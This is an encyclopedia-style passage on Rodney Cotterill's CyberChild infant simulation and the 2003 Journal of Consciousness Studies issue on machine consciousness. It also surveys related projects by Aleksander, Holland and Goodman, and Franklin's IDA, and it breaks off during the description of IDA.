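# Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild in the 2003 machine consciousness issue of the Journal of Consciousness Studies

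## The 2003 special issue and its question

CyberChild was a computer simulation of a very young infant, with a simplified nervous system and body. Rodney Cotterill, a physicist and neuroscientist at the Technical University of Denmark, built it in the hope of finding the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain structures and activity that go together with conscious experience. He first described it in 2003, in a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (volume 10, numbers 4–5) on machine consciousness, which is research that models consciousness in artificial systems or tries to produce it in them. Owen Holland, a robotics researcher, edited the issue. Some contributors were trying to build conscious machines of their own, and others doubted that anyone could tell whether such a machine was conscious. The issue therefore raises both the question of what someone must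 build for a machine to be conscious and the question of how anyone could know that they had succeeded.

### The Banbury workshop

The issue grew out of a workshop titled "Can a machine be conscious?", held at the Banbury Center on Long Island from 13 to 16 May 2001. The Swartz Foundation, which normally funds meetings on brain research, sponsored it. The organisers were the neuroscientist Christof Koch, the philosopher David Chalmers, Rodney Goodman of the California Institute of Technology, Holland, and Jerry Swartz of the foundation. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *2001 Annual Report* (2001), they felt that neuroscientists had gathered enough new data about the brain to inform the classic debates on consciousness, and they chose the design of a conscious machine to focus the discussion. The alternative was that only animals and humans, as products of biological evolution,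 can ever be conscious.

The Swartz Foundation's programme, *Can a Machine Be Conscious?* (2001), lists nineteen talks and a closing debate. The philosopher Eric Dietrich, one of the speakers, wrote up the meeting for an AI journal in *Banbury Bound, or Can a machine be conscious?* (2001). He counted four philosophers, ten or eleven neuroscientists and psychologists, and six or seven computer scientists and engineers.

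At the end, Koch asked for a show of hands from those who would now answer yes to the question in the title, and all but one person raised a hand. In his *Editorial Introduction* to the issue, Holland (2003) recalls that this astonished everyone, and he took it as a sign that machine consciousness was no longer a philosophical diversion but a real possibility. He adds that nobody had asked the question on the first day, so there was no way to know whether the workshop had changed any minds.

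That gap is serious because people who give three days to a meeting about conscious machines may well lean towards yes before they arrive. It is also unclear what they were saying yes to. The engineer Igor Aleksander, who attended, recalls in *Modeling Consciousness in Virtual Computational Machines* (2007) that the 21 people present agreed little on what consciousness is. They could agree on a narrower claim. In his closing remarks, reproduced in Aleksander and Morton's *Systems with 'subjective feelings'* (2019), Koch said that no known law or principle "forbids the existence of subjective feelings in artefacts designed or evolved by humans". A person can accept that without knowing how to make such an artefact. Chalmers has put the optimistic case just as briefly, in the article *How to Make a Soul*: "brains did it, so why shouldn't machines, too?" The vote is decent evidence that a mixed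 group of specialists in 2001 saw no barrier in principle to a conscious machine, but it is hardly evidence that anyone was close to building one.

Dietrich's answer to the workshop's question was "You bet", but his answer on how to test a computer for consciousness was "We can't, yet." Speakers proposed various physical bases for consciousness, including producing language, integrating complex information into a whole, controlling the body intentionally and reporting one's internal states. At the end of each day, he writes, the participants could still imagine a computer carrying out any of these processes and feeling nothing. Dietrich thinks this intuition comes from being conscious and would persist even against the correct theory. If he is right, researchers need some other way to choose between theories, because the intuition counts equally against every theory.

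He also describes an exchange that made the problem concrete. The engineer Demetri Psaltis had presented a program that plays a board game about capturing desert oases with camels. To reduce computation, the program computes only within a small region of the board, which its makers named the "awareness window". The philosopher Andy Clark asked whether this window made the program conscious. Psaltis replied that it was not conscious yet because it needed integration. Koch then suggested that the first conscious computer might differ very little from the ones before it, just as the first conscious animal presumably did. Dietrich disagreed because, in his view, a thing either has experiences or has none. The first conscious computer would therefore differ from its predecessors roughly as people differ from rocks, though probably nobody would notice.

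### What the question means

Much of the confusion at Banbury came from the word "conscious", which has at least two meanings. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as the painfulness of pain. Functional consciousness is the set of functions that consciousness performs in a mind, whether or not anything is felt. A robot that registers damage, pulls its arm away and avoids the same spot next time has some of the functions of pain in a person, but whether it feels pain is a separate question. Stan Franklin, the computer scientist who wrote about a program called IDA for the issue, uses this distinction, which allows a builder to claim that a machine is functionally conscious without taking a position on whether it feels anything.

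Chalmers's "hard problem" is the best-known name for the gap between explaining mental functions and explaining experience. The "easy" problems of consciousness are to explain how people discriminate between things, integrate information, focus attention and report their mental states. They are easy only in the sense that researchers have some idea what an answer would look like. The hard problem is to explain why any of this comes with experience.

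The problem of other minds, which is easily confused with the hard problem, is about how we can know whether others are conscious. Each person is acquainted with their own experience and has to infer everyone else's from behaviour and from likeness to themselves. People make this inference about each other so naturally that they hardly notice it, but a machine's likeness to a person is the very point in dispute. Someone could in principle solve this problem without solving the hard problem, by finding a reliable sign of consciousness without knowing why it works.

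Neuroscientists who look for neural correlates want something of that sort. They can record which brain activity accompanies an experience without first solving the hard problem of why it does. Luc Steels, an AI researcher who also wrote for the issue, illustrates a limit of this approach with digestion. Knowing that food is digested in the stomach and the liver does not explain how digestion works or why the body needs it. A second limit matters more for CyberChild. Researchers can compare an adult volunteer's brain activity with what the volunteer says about the experience. A simulated infant has simulated neurons to record, but it can't describe an experience, so the researcher has to choose some other sign that one is taking place.

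### From workshop to issue

Six of the issue's thirteen authors had spoken at Banbury: Aleksander, Franklin, Goodman, Holland, Steels and the psychologist Susan Blackmore, whose paper kept the title of her talk. The philosopher Catherine Legg (2004), in her review *Machine Consciousness by Owen Holland (Editor)*, notes that the editor solicited some of the essays after the workshop. None of the neuroscientists who spoke at Banbury wrote for the issue, though they and the psychologists had been the largest group there, so the issue leans towards philosophers and people who build things. The publisher also released the issue as a 192-page paperback, *Machine Consciousness* (2003), edited by Holland.

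After the six pages of Holland's introduction come ten papers, which Imprint Academic, the publisher, lists in this order:

- **Pages 7–18.** Aleksander and Barry Dunmall propose axioms, a list of the abilities that an agent needs for minimal consciousness.
- **Pages 19–30.** Blackmore argues that ordinary human consciousness is an illusion, created by memes (ideas and habits that spread by imitation) for their own propagation.
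- **Pages 31–45.** Cotterill presents CyberChild as "a simulation test-bed for consciousness studies".
- **Pages 47–66.** Franklin asks whether IDA, a program that finds new postings for US Navy sailors, is a conscious artefact.
- **Pages 67–75.** Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, argues that science can explain what a system does but not how it feels.
- **Pages 77–109.** Holland and Goodman outline a route to consciousness through robots with internal models, which are representations inside a robot of its surroundings and eventually of itself.
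- **Pages 111–132.** Jesse Prinz, a philosopher, argues that researchers can predict which machines are conscious but can never confirm it.
- **Pages 133–172.** Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley want to replace the muddled everyday concept of consciousness with precise descriptions of the architectures that minds can have.
- **Pages 173–185.** Steels explains the "inner voice", the silent stream of words that people notice when they stop talking.
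- **Pages 187–192.** William Irwin Thompson, a cultural critic, attacks the whole enterprise.

Steels (2003), in *Language Re-Entrance and the 'Inner Voice'*, traces the inner voice to a loop that feeds the output of the speech production system back into the system that understands speech. The agents in his simulations began with a crude language that had no grammatical markers. When a listener failed to understand a sentence, they used the loop to check it, found the ambiguity and invented a marker to remove it. Eventually the whole population shared a simple case grammar. Steels counts the inner voice as part of the experience of being a self, but leaves open whether any robot model will lead to first-person experience. A later reply in the same journal, *A self-regulation model of inner speech* (2007), objects that inner speech does more than check grammar and structures a person's activity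 in general. The objection has some force against Steels's account of how the loop arose, but he had already accepted that people use it to rehearse conversations and criticise their own thoughts.

In *The Borg or Borges?* (2003), Thompson complains that engineers leave consciousness out of their account of human beings, replacing them with a caricature made of switches and neural nets, and then announce that they can give consciousness to machines. He compares them with social scientists who explained the sacred by its function in society and concluded that worshippers had really been revering society. He calls the engineers' approach a successful "scam" for raising research money, citing Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which promised an autonomously thinking machine and failed.

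Thompson's charge of caricature is worth keeping in mind when reading the builders' papers, because a model of one function of consciousness is easy to mistake for a model of the whole. The charge does not settle whether a machine could be conscious, since a project with a bad theory and good publicity may still be attempting something possible.

### Sorting the papers

In her review, Legg puts Harnad, Blackmore, Prinz and Thompson at the philosophical end, and Cotterill, Franklin, and Holland and Goodman at the engineering end. She treats Sloman and Chrisley, and Aleksander and Dunmall, as a bridge between the two, and leaves Steels out. The engineering papers disappointed her because none seemed to have many real results yet. She also regrets that nobody in the volume systematically examined the word "machine". That is a little unfair to Harnad, who opens *Can a machine be conscious?* by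 saying that the answer depends entirely on what one means by "machine".

Stefaan Van Ryssen reviewed the book for *Leonardo*, a journal of art and science, and sorted the papers by which dinner guests would enjoy them. In *Machine Consciousness*, he assigns CyberChild, IDA, and Holland and Goodman's robots to pragmatic engineers, whose motto is "if we can't understand it, let's try to build it". He assigns Aleksander and Dunmall's paper to believers in the Turing test, for whom acting conscious is good enough. The paper fits that group badly because its axioms are about an agent's inner states, such as whether it can imagine things that are not in front of it.

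Both reviewers, then, put the same three projects together. It is a fair grouping as far as it goes, but it says how the authors work and not what they are trying to make. For that, the most useful scheme came a few years later from David Gamez, a computer scientist at the University of Essex who worked with Holland on a later robot. Gamez (2008), in *Progress in machine consciousness*, divides the field into four areas:

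- **Behaviour (MC1).** Machines that behave in ways that people manage only when conscious, such as holding a conversation. How they do it is irrelevant, and a huge table of stored responses would count.
- **Cognitive traits (MC2).** Machines with characteristics that researchers associate with consciousness, such as imagination, emotions or a self. A simulation of fear need not involve real fear, Gamez remarks, any more than a computer model of the gold price contains gold.
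- **Architecture (MC3).** Machines with an internal organisation that someone claims is a cause or correlate of human consciousness. An example is a system built on Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which a content becomes conscious when it wins a competition and the system broadcasts it to many specialised processes.
- **Real experience (MC4).** Machines that are phenomenally conscious.

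A project can belong to several areas at once, and success in one does not guarantee success in another. Gamez allows, for instance, that a device made of living neurons might have experiences without having the architecture of the human mind or showing any sign of those experiences in its behaviour. The scheme also clarifies which areas an objection applies to. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols, without understanding any of it. If his argument works, it counts against only one of the four areas, machines with real experience. The hard problem also applies only to that area.

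Gamez puts Holland and Goodman's early robot experiments under cognitive traits, since internal models are among the things that accompany consciousness in people, and he notes that the two researchers did not claim their simple system was conscious. CyberChild falls under three headings because Cotterill modelled an architecture to identify the neural correlates of consciousness, hoped that real experience might appear in the simulation, and planned to look for it in the infant's behaviour.

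This makes CyberChild the more ambitious project, and Gamez also uses it in one of his replies to the hard problem. He argues that somebody might create the conditions for consciousness without understanding what causes it. His example is Cotterill's proposal that consciousness could emerge in a detailed simulation of an infant that develops by interacting with its environment. The reply is reasonable, since parents produce conscious infants without a theory of consciousness. But parents readily believe that their infant is conscious, and Cotterill could not assume the same confidence about a simulation. Without a theory of why experience arises, he would have to judge from behaviour alone whether the simulation was conscious.

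## Cotterill's case for simulating an infant

In a lecture at the American Museum of Natural History in New York in July 2003, Cotterill explained his theory of which brain circuits consciousness needs and what an animal gains from it. In *Evolution, Cognition, Consciousness, Intelligence and Creativity*, Cotterill (2003) proposes reversing the usual order of stimulus and response for consciousness. He thinks most scientists in the field assume, without saying so, that consciousness comes between a stimulus and the response to it, as when someone reads a sentence, thinks about it, and then reads on or gives up. He suspects that people find this picture obvious because it is right about simple reflexes, such as the kick that follows a doctor's tap on the knee.

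### Movement before sensation

His first example is the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which swims by rotating a flagellum, a tail that works like a ship's propeller. The bacterium moves forward when the flagellum turns anticlockwise, and tumbles and sets off in a new direction when it turns clockwise. The direction of rotation depends on the concentrations of chemicals inside the cell, which depend in turn on how much food the bacterium has absorbed over the last few seconds. If it has found enough, it keeps going, and otherwise it tumbles. The new direction may be no better, but trying one is still better than continuing where there is too little food.

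So the bacterium moves first and learns about its surroundings afterwards. Cotterill treats its movement as the stimulus and the feedback from its surroundings as the response, and he calls the strategy "self-paced probing". He overstates the case by adding that the bacterium has no senses, since *E. coli* has receptor proteins in its membrane that detect some chemicals outside the cell. But his argument depends only on the fact that the bacterium has to swim to find out where those chemicals are more concentrated.

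Cotterill had already made the evolutionary argument in *Did Consciousness Evolve from Self-Paced Probing of the Environment* (2000). Single cells probe their environment but lack the nervous system that a reflex requires, so probing must be older than reflexes. He proposes that the brain structures behind consciousness evolved as additions to this old strategy, not as the top of a hierarchy with reflexes at the bottom. The argument that probing came first is sound, but the proposal about consciousness is a hypothesis, because the age of probing does not show that consciousness grew out of it.

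Animals with nervous systems also learn by moving. Cotterill describes an experiment in which Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues made honeybees fly through a short tube with a chessboard pattern on its inner surface. The nectar was a metre away, but the bees' dances afterwards signalled a distance of several tens of metres. Bees evidently judge distance by how much of the scene moves past them as they fly, so the dense pattern made them overestimate it.

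Cotterill argues that every act of human cognition involves a muscular movement, though sometimes only an imagined one, as when a reader's eyes scan the page or a listener silently mimics the speaker. To demonstrate this, he asks people to count the Fs in a sentence that begins "Finished files are the result of months of scientific study". It contains six, but most people, Cotterill included, find only three. They miss the other three, which are all in the word "of" and sound like a V. He concludes that conscious attention to a letter activates the part of the brain that directs the mouth to pronounce it. But he has people read aloud while they count, so their brains are directing their mouths anyway. The test may show that people search for a letter partly by its sound, but it can't show that conscious attention always needs a planned movement.

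### The loop inside the brain

Cotterill uses the term "muscle-directing region" for the premotor and supplementary motor areas, which plan movements, while the primary motor cortex activates the muscles. He claims that nothing becomes conscious unless the muscle-directing region is active, though the person doesn't have to move.

When this region sends out a movement command, it also sends a copy of the command, called an efference copy, back to the brain's sensory areas. When a woman is walking through a wood, for example, her brain plans a step, and the copy gives her sensory areas an expectation of how the ground will feel. If the sensation matches that expectation when her foot lands, she walks on without noticing the step. If her foot goes into a hole, the two don't match, and the failed step becomes the focus of her attention.

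The copy also lets an animal distinguish touching from being touched. The skin may send much the same signals in both cases, but only touching comes with a copy of a command. Cotterill thinks raw sensations come from this labelling of self-caused input, together with attention and some way of evaluating the outcome.

Once a brain has such a loop, signals can travel round it while the muscles stay still, and the brain previews the result of a movement without making it. On this theory, thinking is just this previewing, which is why people can imagine hearing themselves speak. Cotterill places working memory in the prefrontal cortex, where it holds several possible actions at once while the brain compares them. He likens this to writing the options on a blackboard and rubbing out the worse ones until one remains.

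The brain also has to select which signals receive attention. Cotterill points to a part of the thalamus that gates signals on their way to the cortex. The anterior cingulate, a region that receives pain signals, controls this gate. He finds this unsurprising, because an animal that learns by probing the world will sometimes get hurt.

The evidence for the theory is uneven. Benjamin Libet and colleagues studied patients who were awake during brain surgery and found that a tap on the hand takes about half a second to become conscious. A signal can cross the whole brain in about a tenth of a second. Cotterill infers that the signals spend the rest of the time circulating, which is plausible, but the delay doesn't establish which loop they circulate in. Jane Pedersen and colleagues provide more direct support. They found that the muscle-directing region becomes active when a person is only expecting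 a sensation, though this doesn't establish that consciousness would disappear without the region. Cotterill also mentions Phineas Gage, the railway worker who survived an iron rod through the front of his head in 1848. Gage lost much of his prefrontal cortex but kept his muscle-directing region, and he remained conscious. This fits the theory, but it is better evidence that consciousness can survive without much of the prefrontal cortex than that it needs the muscle-directing region.

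Efference copies alone can't be enough for consciousness. Cotterill accepts that the brain uses them unconsciously to correct vision when the eyes and head move at the same time. He also accepts Chris Frith's suggestion that people with schizophrenia hear voices because their efference copies fail and they mistake their own inner voice for someone else's. These people are still conscious, so Cotterill has to suppose that the fault is selective. His claim is therefore about the whole circuit, including attention and evaluation, which makes it harder to test on any single part.

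The circuit works on what Cotterill calls schemata, which are stored links between sequences of movements and the sensory feedback they bring. He credits *E. coli* with two, one for swimming on and one for tumbling. People have a great many and run most of them unconsciously. In his theory, a raw sensation occurs when attention accompanies a schema. Emotion comes from the fit between an animal's current drive and its situation, and feels good or bad depending on how good the fit is.

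### Reflexes learned in a lifetime

Philosophers ask why a zombie, a creature that looks human but feels nothing, could not do everything that people do. Cotterill answers that an animal trying out new behaviour has to know which of its sensations it has caused, because those are the only ones it can control. He then says that raw sensation is this ability. He compares this to a biographer of Mark Twain who keeps finding a man called Samuel Clemens in all the same places, and finally realises that they are the same person.

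The comparison assumes what Cotterill needs to prove. An engineer can program a robot to subtract the noise of its own motors from the sound in its microphone, and few people would conclude that the robot feels anything. Cotterill could reply that the robot lacks the rest of the circuit, but he would still face the hard problem for the full circuit.

Cotterill holds that consciousness enables an animal to acquire novel context-specific reflexes, which are automatic responses that it learns during its life and that suit a particular situation. This claim does not depend on the identity. His example is a sentence about a forest ranger who would not permit visitors to enter a park without a permit. A fluent reader effortlessly stresses the two uses of "permit" differently. This has to be learned and depends on the context, but after years of practice it is as automatic as a knee jerk.

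Infants have nearly all of this learning ahead of them. A child has to attend to every step when learning to walk and every syllable when learning to speak. With practice these become automatic, and the child can attend to the journey or the sentence as a whole. Infants also join small movements into larger ones. A baby who wants to roll over soon discovers that it takes little effort to turn the head, then the shoulders and then the hips. Cotterill suspects that the brain adds such lessons to its repertoire during dreams, and points out that infants dream much more than adults. He is sure that he bit his own fingers a few times as a baby, and that his trained brain now prevents this when he eats.

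A simulated infant can begin with very few learned reflexes, so an observer has a better chance of seeing a new one appear. A simulated adult would need many before it could do anything recognisably adult.

### A body with simple needs

Cotterill (2003), in *CyberChild*, gave the infant two senses, hearing and touch, and muscles for making sounds, feeding and controlling its bladder. He chose these functions because they matter at the very start of human life. The infant has pain receptors that respond to three conditions:

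- **Hunger.** There is too little milk in the stomach and, at the same time, too little sugar in the blood.
- **A full bladder.**
- **An unchanged diaper.**

Gamez adds that the body has limbs, a stomach, and muscle spindles, which are sensors that register how far a muscle has stretched. Milk raises blood glucose, and using energy lowers it. If blood glucose reaches zero, the infant counts as dead. As the body uses up the milk, it produces urine, which collects in the bladder and makes the infant increasingly uncomfortable.

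The infant has drives to find food and avoid discomfort. It can raise a feeding bottle to its mouth and hold in its urine by tensing its bladder muscle. But these abilities cannot keep it alive for long, so it depends on a human operator and has to let the operator know what state it is in.

The theory applies to this dependence because a cry is a movement and the operator's reaction is the feedback. Since the infant can't fetch milk or change a diaper, crying is its most useful way of probing its surroundings, and it has a reason to get better at crying.

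### Twenty units for each brain area

A simulated neural network controls the body. Gamez lists several of its areas, which Cotterill named after parts of the real brain: the premotor cortex, the supplementary motor cortex, the frontal eye fields, the thalamic nuclei, the hippocampus and the amygdala. Cotterill connected them according to the known anatomy, including efference-copy connections from the premotor and supplementary motor areas to the areas that receive sensory signals. His theory treats these connections as vital. It is odd that he included the frontal eye fields, because they plan eye movements and CyberChild could not see. Presumably he included them because he was copying the anatomy as a whole.

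Each area consists of twenty units. A unit stands for a group of neurons, and in Cotterill's design it is binary, so that it is either on or off. About half the units in an area are active at any one time. If exactly ten of the twenty are on, the number of possible patterns in one area is

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

If nine or eleven active units also count as "about half", the number rises to 520,676. Two areas with exactly ten active units each could together form about 34 billion patterns. So the network was large enough to have many different states.

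Choosing one pattern out of 184,756 takes about 17.5 bits, a little more than two characters of plain text. That is all the whole simulated hippocampus could represent at any one moment, although the connections between units could store more over time. The network therefore modelled how the parts of a brain connect, with very little detail inside each part. This might be enough if consciousness depends mainly on the wiring between areas, as Cotterill believed, but CyberChild left out most of what would matter if consciousness depends on what happens among the neurons within an area.

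### One feeding and one wet diaper

This example uses invented numbers to show how the infant's needs interact. Suppose the infant uses 20 units of glucose an hour. While its stomach contains milk, it also digests 20 millilitres an hour, which adds 30 units of glucose and 15 millilitres of urine. Hunger hurts when the stomach holds less than 10 millilitres and glucose is below 30 units. The bladder hurts when it holds 45 millilitres.

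| Hour | Milk (ml) | Glucose | Bladder (ml) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | The infant is comfortable. |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 15 | It is still comfortable. |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 30 | Its stomach is empty, but it has plenty of glucose and feels no hunger pain. |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | 30 | Glucose is falling but is still above 30. |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 30 | Hunger pain begins and the infant cries. The operator gives it 60 ml of milk. |
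| 5 | 40 | 30 | 45 | The bladder is full and hurts. The infant wets its diaper, and the wet diaper hurts until the operator changes it. |

Without the bottle at hour 4, the infant would run out of glucose at hour 5 and die. The milk saves it but also fills its bladder, so meeting one need creates another.

At hour 5 the infant cries again. If it has only one cry, the operator may well bring a second bottle, because a bottle worked last time. But the infant has plenty of milk, and its diaper is still wet. If the infant later happens to make a shorter cry when it is wet, and the operator changes the diaper sooner, the network could store the link between that movement of the vocal muscles and the relief that followed. After enough repetitions, a wet diaper would set off the short cry and hunger the long one.

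A pair of cries like this would fit Cotterill's description of a novel context-specific reflex, because he would not have built them in, each would suit a particular need, and the infant would produce them automatically. Holding its urine until it heard the operator nearby could be another such reflex, and would also use the infant's hearing. According to Gamez, Cotterill planned to look for behaviour like this, such as an ability to change how the infant communicated with the operator, and then to connect it with activity in the network. Such a reflex might not prove that the infant felt anything.

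### How the project ended

Cotterill reported in 2003 that "no suggestion of consciousness has yet emerged" in CyberChild and that the project was still in its very early stages. He saw no fundamental reason why consciousness could not eventually develop in the simulation and be observed there.

In her *Book review*, Legg called this conclusion "disappointingly weak". She also noticed that the infant did not seem to have acquired any new reflexes. This is the more serious complaint, because consciousness was always a distant hope, but the simulation had to learn new reflexes before Cotterill could look for consciousness in it.

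Cotterill's plea that it was early days is fair, since he was offering only a first brief description of the project. The early stage of the work explains the lack of results better than it supports his optimism. Nearly everyone at Banbury had already agreed in 2001 that a machine could be conscious. The simulation would have strengthened the case if it had learned something, but Cotterill had no such learning to report in 2003.

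More than three years later, CyberChild was still unfinished. Cotterill told Gamez on 8 December 2006 that he was working on the hippocampus. In his lecture, he described the hippocampus as a temporary store for memories that may become permanent, and said it interacts with the rest of the cortex while the sleeping brain consolidates what it has learned. A simulated infant without a working hippocampus might respond to its operator from moment to moment but retain nothing it learned.

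Arrabales wrote in *Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild* (March 2007) that, as far as he knew, the project had no official website, which probably made it harder for others to take up. Cotterill died that June. Gamez (2008) wrote in his doctoral thesis that further work on CyberChild was unlikely, and there is no known continuation.

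## Three other ways to build a conscious machine

CyberChild copies the anatomy of the brain, whereas the issue's other builders started from what being conscious is like (Aleksander and Dunmall), the design of robot controllers (Holland and Goodman), or a psychological theory (Franklin). By 2003 all of them could point to a system that did some of what they wanted, but Cotterill could not.

### Five axioms from introspection

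Aleksander looks inward, writes down what being conscious seems to involve, and asks what machinery could produce each part. He acknowledges in *Models Consciousness* (2004) that psychologists shun introspection, but he considers it good enough for developing designs. He and Dunmall call the results axioms, using the word more loosely than mathematicians do. Each axiom formally states an intuitive belief, and they did not claim to have a rigorous deductive system.

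There are five axioms. Each begins as a statement in the first person, and Aleksander then works out what mechanism it requires:

- **Depiction.** I am in the middle of a world that is "out there". The network needs cells that respond to small elements of the world, and it has to lock their signals to muscular signals about where those elements are.
- **Imagination.** I can recall that world and imagine others that I have never experienced. Cells that form closed loops can keep firing when the input has gone.
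- **Attention.** I am conscious only of what I attend to. Signals that locate important events direct the senses towards them. For attention to imagined things, the network generates similar muscular signals internally.
- **Planning.** I imagine future events and act to get what I want. The network links its depictions into sequences, which it learns from experience and replays in imagination.
- **Emotion.** My emotions affect my decisions, and my decisions affect my emotions. Some structures, perhaps innate ones, continually evaluate what the network perceives and imagines before it acts.

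Depiction is the most distinctive of these. When a person's eyes move, the image of a cup slides across the retina, yet the cup seems to stay on the table. A network could achieve this by combining the image with a signal from the eye muscles, so that it represents the cup in the same place wherever the eyes point. Aleksander cites about a dozen studies of brain cells that combine signals in this way, including visual cells whose firing depends on the direction of gaze. The studies are good evidence that brains combine the two kinds of signal, but they don't show that this produces the feeling of being in a world, since an animal would need to combine them just to reach for the cup.

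Like Aleksander, Cotterill thought that signals about movement were essential, and his efference copies could supply the signals that Aleksander's depictions need. But Cotterill copied the brain's wiring and waited for abilities to appear, whereas Aleksander specifies the abilities first and then looks for wiring that would provide them. In practice, Aleksander also borrows heavily from the brain's layout.

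Dunmall designed the Neural Representation Modeller, the software for building the networks. As Gamez explains, its neurons use lookup tables instead of the adjustable weights found in most artificial neurons. During training, a neuron stores the correct output for each input pattern. Afterwards, when it receives a new pattern, it gives the output stored for the closest match. For example, if a neuron has been trained to output 1 for the pattern 1100 and 0 for 0011, it outputs 1 for 1101, which differs from 1100 in one place and from 0011 in three. For 0110, which is equally far from both, it chooses its output at random.

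Aleksander's group used networks of this kind to model the imagining of colours and shapes in 1998 and the planning of stacking movements in 2001. In 2002 it had a mobile robot that could depict its surroundings from its own point of view, recall things it was not attending to, pick out a colour of interest and go and get its target. Aleksander credits the robot with only half of the planning axiom. None of the projects he lists up to 2003 covers emotion, the fifth axiom, which he still planned to work on. CyberChild, with its hunger and wet diapers, therefore had more of that axiom in 2003 than Aleksander's own machines did. A later design of his added a module that evaluates the network's "thoughts" before another module carries out the best plan.

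Aleksander wrote in 2004 that his five axioms seem to be a necessary set, while a sufficient set "may be very large and investigator dependent". On this view, a machine needs all five abilities to be conscious but may also need others, and researchers might never agree on which.

Imagination may not even be necessary for consciousness. Some people report that they can't call up mental images, and nobody thinks they are unconscious. Aleksander could answer that they still recall the world in some other form, or that they imagine sounds or movements. But then the imagination axiom would cover almost any kind of memory, and a machine could satisfy it much more easily. He does treat his list of axioms as preliminary, so this is more a reason to revise it than to throw it out.

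### A robot that maps its own experience

In *Robots with internal models* (2003), Holland and Goodman introduce themselves as engineers who would like to build a conscious machine but may know very little about consciousness. They take some comfort from Francis Crick's advice not to define the word too early. They also think consciousness has something to do with the operation of a sophisticated control system, and they know more about control systems than most philosophers do.

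Holland and Goodman's argument goes back to their talk at Banbury. In *(Autonomous robots) +(Dynamic environment) +(Intelligent control) =Consciousness*, they point out that the animals people suspect of being conscious tend to seem highly intelligent. In engineering, the most intelligent controllers use a model to predict the results of an action and adapt the model as they go. Perhaps, then, something in the structure of such controllers makes consciousness possible. Holland and Goodman planned to start with a simple robot in a simple environment and gradually make the environment more challenging, so that the robot would have to become more intelligent to cope.

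Many factories use controllers with internal models, and nobody thinks these controllers are conscious. Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, notes that they usually model only the machine under control and treat the surroundings as a source of disturbances. Holland (2006), in *Could We Build a Conscious Robot*, argues that an intelligent robot has to simulate both itself and its environment to make good decisions, and that the self-model may support some of the phenomena of consciousness. This idea is appealing because conscious people experience both a self and a world, and a robot needs models of both to plan. Evolution could have given animals such models for the same practical reasons.

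The experiments in the 2003 paper were much simpler. Holland and Goodman used a simulated Khepera, a small wheeled robot with rangefinders that measure the distance to nearby objects. They programmed it to follow walls and avoid obstacles, and let it drive around while a clustering method recorded what it sensed and did. Fredrik Linåker and Lars Niklasson had developed the method, which relies on the robot's situation often staying much the same for a while. A robot driving along a wall gets nearly the same distance readings and sends nearly the same commands to its wheels at every moment. The method groups these similar moments into a single "concept".

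For example, suppose the robot takes sixty readings as it goes round a corner. It could store them as three entries made from two concepts: "wall on the right, driving straight" forty times, "wall ahead, turning left" five times, and "wall on the right, driving straight" another fifteen times.

Each concept contains both distances and movements, so a researcher can also reconstruct the map implicit in the robot's memory. Holland and Goodman did this by plotting each movement in turn and drawing the walls at the recorded distances, a method Linåker and Niklasson call inversion. It lets an outsider see the robot's internal model, which is an advantage over CyberChild, where an observer would have to interpret patterns of active units.

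Holland and Goodman found that the model could control the robot accurately and help with its decisions. It could also cope with new or incomplete data and detect anomalies. If someone put a box halfway along the wall, for instance, the readings would no longer match the stored sequence.

In a later experiment, Tom Ziemke, Dan-Anders Jirenhed and Germund Hesslow gave a simulated Khepera robot a network that predicted its next sensory input, and then "blindfolded" it by cutting off the real input. Gamez reports that the robot behaved much as before when it steered by its own predictions, though the activity inside its network was very different. This is close to what Cotterill meant by previewing a movement, and it required far less than a model of the brain. It suggests that previewing by itself is too easy to achieve to be a sign of consciousness.

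Holland and Goodman did not claim that their robot was conscious. In her *Book review*, Legg objects that they had planned a succession of robots with ever more sophisticated models, but seem only to have run some simulations. She adds that the central idea, a robot that includes itself in its model of the world, is not new. Her first complaint is fair given the plan, but it undervalues the experiment a little, since a simulation can show that a robot's own data are enough to build a usable model. A more important limitation is that the model recorded how the robot moved but had no separate representation of its body, so the step that was supposed to lead to consciousness was still to come.

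Holland tried to build a conscious machine with CRONOS, a robot whose skeleton and muscles closely followed the human body. A British research council gave the project a grant of £500,000. *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* traces the idea behind the project to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who noted in the 1940s that an organism could behave intelligently by using a small model of the world and of its own possible actions. CRONOS was to have separate but interacting models of the world and of itself. Its model of itself was SIMNOS, a physics simulation of its body that would be kept up to date with information from the robot's camera. CRONOS could then try out an action in SIMNOS before performing it.

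When Gamez described the project in early 2007, the robot and the simulation were complete, but the experiments were still to come and only months of funding remained. The project ended that year without producing a conscious robot. CRONOS's body moved far more realistically than CyberChild's. The robot had a reason to predict what its arm would do, but it had no counterpart to an infant's hunger that would give it a reason of its own to move the arm.

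### One posting in the US Navy

Franklin's program, IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent), found new postings for US Navy sailors at the end of their tours of duty. The Navy employed about 280 people, called detailers, to do this. Franklin wrote in *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work* that IDA could do all of a detailer's work except write the final orders. It exchanged emails with sailors, searched databases and followed about sixty Navy policies.

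IDA's design follows Baars's global workspace theory. In this theory, the mind's specialised processes rarely communicate with one another, so a broadcast to all of them helps when a problem is new and it isn't clear which of them can solve it. In IDA, these processes are pieces of code called codelets.

Suppose an aircraft technician emails IDA to ask for a posting on the West Coast. Codelets that recognise particular pieces of text identify the message as one of a few dozen types and write its contents into working memory. An attention codelet, which monitors working memory for one kind of situation, detects the request. It forms a coalition with the few codelets that carry the details, such as the technician's name and preferred location. The coalition competes with any others for the "spotlight" of consciousness. If it wins, IDA broadcasts the coalition's contents to every codelet.

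Some codelets respond to the broadcast by activating relevant behaviours, such as looking up the sailor's personnel record. IDA's built-in drives also activate behaviours that would satisfy them, and behaviours activate one another. IDA then carries out the most active behaviour, provided its activation is above a threshold and its preconditions hold.

One round of this accomplishes very little, so a posting takes many. IDA draws up a short list of jobs from the Navy's database and calculates how well each one fits:

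fitness = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures how suitable the job is in one respect, such as moving costs, and each w is that f's weight. Every f goes through the spotlight separately before IDA calculates the total.

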